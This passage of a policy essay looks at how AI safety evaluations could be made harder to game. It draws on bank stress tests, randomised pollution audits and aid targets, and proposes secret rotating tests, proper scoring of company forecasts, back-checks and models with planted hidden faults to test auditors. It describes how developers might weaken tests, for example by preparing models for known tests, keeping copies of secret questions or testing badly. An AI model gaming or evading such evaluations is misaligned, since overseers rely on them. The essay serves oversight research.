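The most direct remedy is to have outsiders set the target instead of the organisation, but they usually know less about what is achievable or where the dangers lie. Schuermann describes a partial solution used by American bank supervisors. Every year the Federal Reserve writes a new crisis scenario in which unemployment must rise by at least four percentage points and reach at least 10%. This rule stops the scenario from becoming too gentle after several good years, because if unemployment starts at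 5%, it has to double.

A common scenario does not test every bank equally. A bank with few mortgages would survive a collapse in house prices whatever its other problems. The Federal Reserve therefore also has each bank write a scenario that targets its own weaknesses and is at least as severe as the official one. This draws on the bank's knowledge without letting it make the test easier. Supervisors also learn from the bank's choice of scenario, because choosing a harmless one shows that the bank does not understand its risks or does not want to discuss them.

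AI companies could divide the work in a similar way. A company would propose tests for dangers that only its staff know about, and an outside body would set the minimum difficulty. For the volunteer study, the body might require that the test catch a chatbot already known to be dangerous in at least nine trials out of ten. In aid, a panel could estimate before a project starts how likely it is to meet its target even if the funder pays for nothing. The panel would immediately see that 300 nurses was an easy target. Nobody seems to have tested whether such grading leads organisations to choose better targets.

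The best evidence for outside testing comes from banks that went through two tests. A few months after the 2010 European test, a separate Irish test found that the country's four largest banks needed €24 billion in capital. Eight banks, five of them Spanish, fell short in the 2011 European test, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011), but no Spanish bank had to raise capital as a result. A Spanish test in 2012 found a capital shortfall of €57 billion. Schuermann attributes these differences at least partly to supervisors' use of independent models in the later tests. Conditions were also getting worse, so part of the increase may reflect new losses.

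Keeping a test secret prevents companies from preparing their models for it. An outside body might hold 40 laboratory procedures, draw two at random for each volunteer study and never use them again. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep some of their methods private for this reason. Comparing a model's scores on a published test and a secret one of equal difficulty would show how much of the published score came from preparation. The rebuilt version of ExploitBench could not show this for Astra because the new flaws may have been harder to exploit.

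If a test is secret, outside experts cannot find mistakes in it, and a company cannot easily challenge an unfair result. The test also may not stay secret, because the company could keep a copy if testers have to run the questions on its computers. A target set by outsiders does not rule out evasion either, as the late listing of patients in English hospitals suggests.

The EU comes closest to having this feature. Its code of practice requires signatories to get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, but it leaves thresholds largely to the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, could hold a set of secret tests and renew them, but it has no general power to make companies take them.

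### Forecasts that somebody scores

Before an outside test, a company could also announce how likely it thinks each result is, and someone could score the forecast afterwards. If the company gave itself a 98% chance of passing, readers would know it expected to learn little from the test. The forecast would also give them some idea of how hard the target is, even if the overseer never asked.

The company would be tempted to shade its forecasts, so the score has to reward honesty. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose a company privately believes that specialists have a 30% chance of getting past its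 filter in two weeks:

| Published forecast | Score if they get past | Score if they do not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The company expects to do best by publishing 30%. In general, if p is the published forecast and q is what the company believes, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

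The first part disappears when the company is honest. The second part depends only on how uncertain the result is. A company that is 98% sure of passing an easy test expects a score of about 0.02, far better than the 0.21 an honest company expects on a harder test. Ranking companies by Brier score would therefore reward easy tests. To avoid this, outside forecasters could predict the same results, and readers could compare the company's score with theirs.

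The company could reveal more about the test itself by making a second forecast about whether a model known to be dangerous would pass. The testers could then run that model and score the prediction. If the company expected the dangerous model to pass too, everyone would know in advance that the test was no better than Test A. Outsiders would have to run both tests, because a company could otherwise make its own forecast come true by testing its model badly.

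Scoring works poorly for rare events. A company that believes a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance but publishes 1 in 1,000 worsens its expected score by less than 0.0001. Detecting the dishonesty would take well over a thousand such forecasts.

Nobody appears to have tried this feature as a way to get organisations to choose more informative targets, in aid or in AI. It would be easy to try, since companies already make informal forecasts. They would only have to give probabilities instead of phrases such as Anthropic's "moderate confidence", which might mean 50% or 75%. According to Brundage and colleagues, when METR assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it drew on private statements from OpenAI about the company's expectations for future models. If OpenAI had published those expectations as probabilities, outsiders could have checked them later.

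### Where the evidence may not carry over

In Gujarat, an engineer could test the same chimney as the auditor and directly measure the pollution that harmed people's health, and Olken's engineers could dig up the road. An outside group can repeat the volunteer study and confirm that the chatbot reduced errors by 30%, but it cannot measure how much the chatbot would help a real attacker. Back-checks should therefore work best for narrower claims, such as that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests or that testers gave a model as much time as they reported. They would not have settled whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace a leading biologist, because repeating the tests would produce the same scores and the same disagreement about what they mean.

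AI also has fewer interchangeable auditors to assign at random. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all able to do much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI full-time, and they specialise. SecureBio tests for biological risks and Apollo Research mainly for deception, so a biology audit might have only two or three candidates. The same auditors would repeatedly audit the same few companies. Olken warns that repeated contact could make auditors easier to bribe, which his single round of audits could not test.

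The back-checkers in Gujarat, who repeated the auditors' tests, had no stake in the results. They came from engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit the plants, so they weren't competing with the auditors or seeking the plants' business. AI evaluation is a small field, so people who repeat a test may well hope to work with the original testers later. Government institutes could do the back-checks if they had enough staff.

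Researchers could randomise claims rather than companies, because there are too few large developers (about six) to repeat the Gujarat experiment by assigning half of them to a new system. If each of six companies published 50 checkable claims about its safeguards, an outside body could tell the companies which random half of the claims it would back-check. Later it could check all 300 and compare how often the claims in each half were true.

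The hardest problem is that the worst risks are rare. The crisis in Ireland exposed the weakness of the European stress test within four months, but a weak test for biological weapons might go unnoticed for many years, and the first evidence against it could be a catastrophe. Planted faults would be one substitute for real failures. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could give auditors a model with a hidden fault and publish how many of them found it. This would show which auditors can find the kinds of faults the regulator thought to plant, but a real danger might be of a kind nobody had thought of.

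### How strong the evidence is

| Rank | Feature | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors assigned at random, paid from a pool and back-checked | Experiment with 473 plants | Cannot separate the parts; targets already fixed |
| 2 | Certain audits | Experiment with 608 villages | Concerns missing money, not the choice of target |
| 3 | Disclosure with independent appeals | Comparison of 20,686 projects over time | Ratings may rise because targets become easier |
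| 4 | Tests that outsiders set and renew | Irish and Spanish banks tested twice | Conditions worsened between the tests |
| 5 | Failure that the tested party can survive | One American and one European test | Several other differences between the tests |
| 6 | Scored forecasts | Mathematics only | No trial |

The first two could be swapped, since both experiments were large and well designed. Gujarat ranks first because it directly measured whether auditors reported truthfully on the companies they audited. Outside testing ranks above survivable failure because banks in Ireland and Spain got very different results when supervisors used their own models, whereas the evidence for survivable failure is a comparison between two continents.

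The features with the strongest evidence are mostly the ones that deal least directly with easy targets. Both experiments left the standard unchanged and made people more honest about meeting it. The features that would show or change how hard a test is, such as outside grading and scored forecasts, have little or no experimental support. A regulator that adopted only the best-tested remedies could end up with independent, well-paid and back-checked auditors who truthfully report that every model has passed Test A. To avoid that, it would also have to let the auditors choose the test, or draw one from a secret set. Nobody has yet tried that combination on AI companies.
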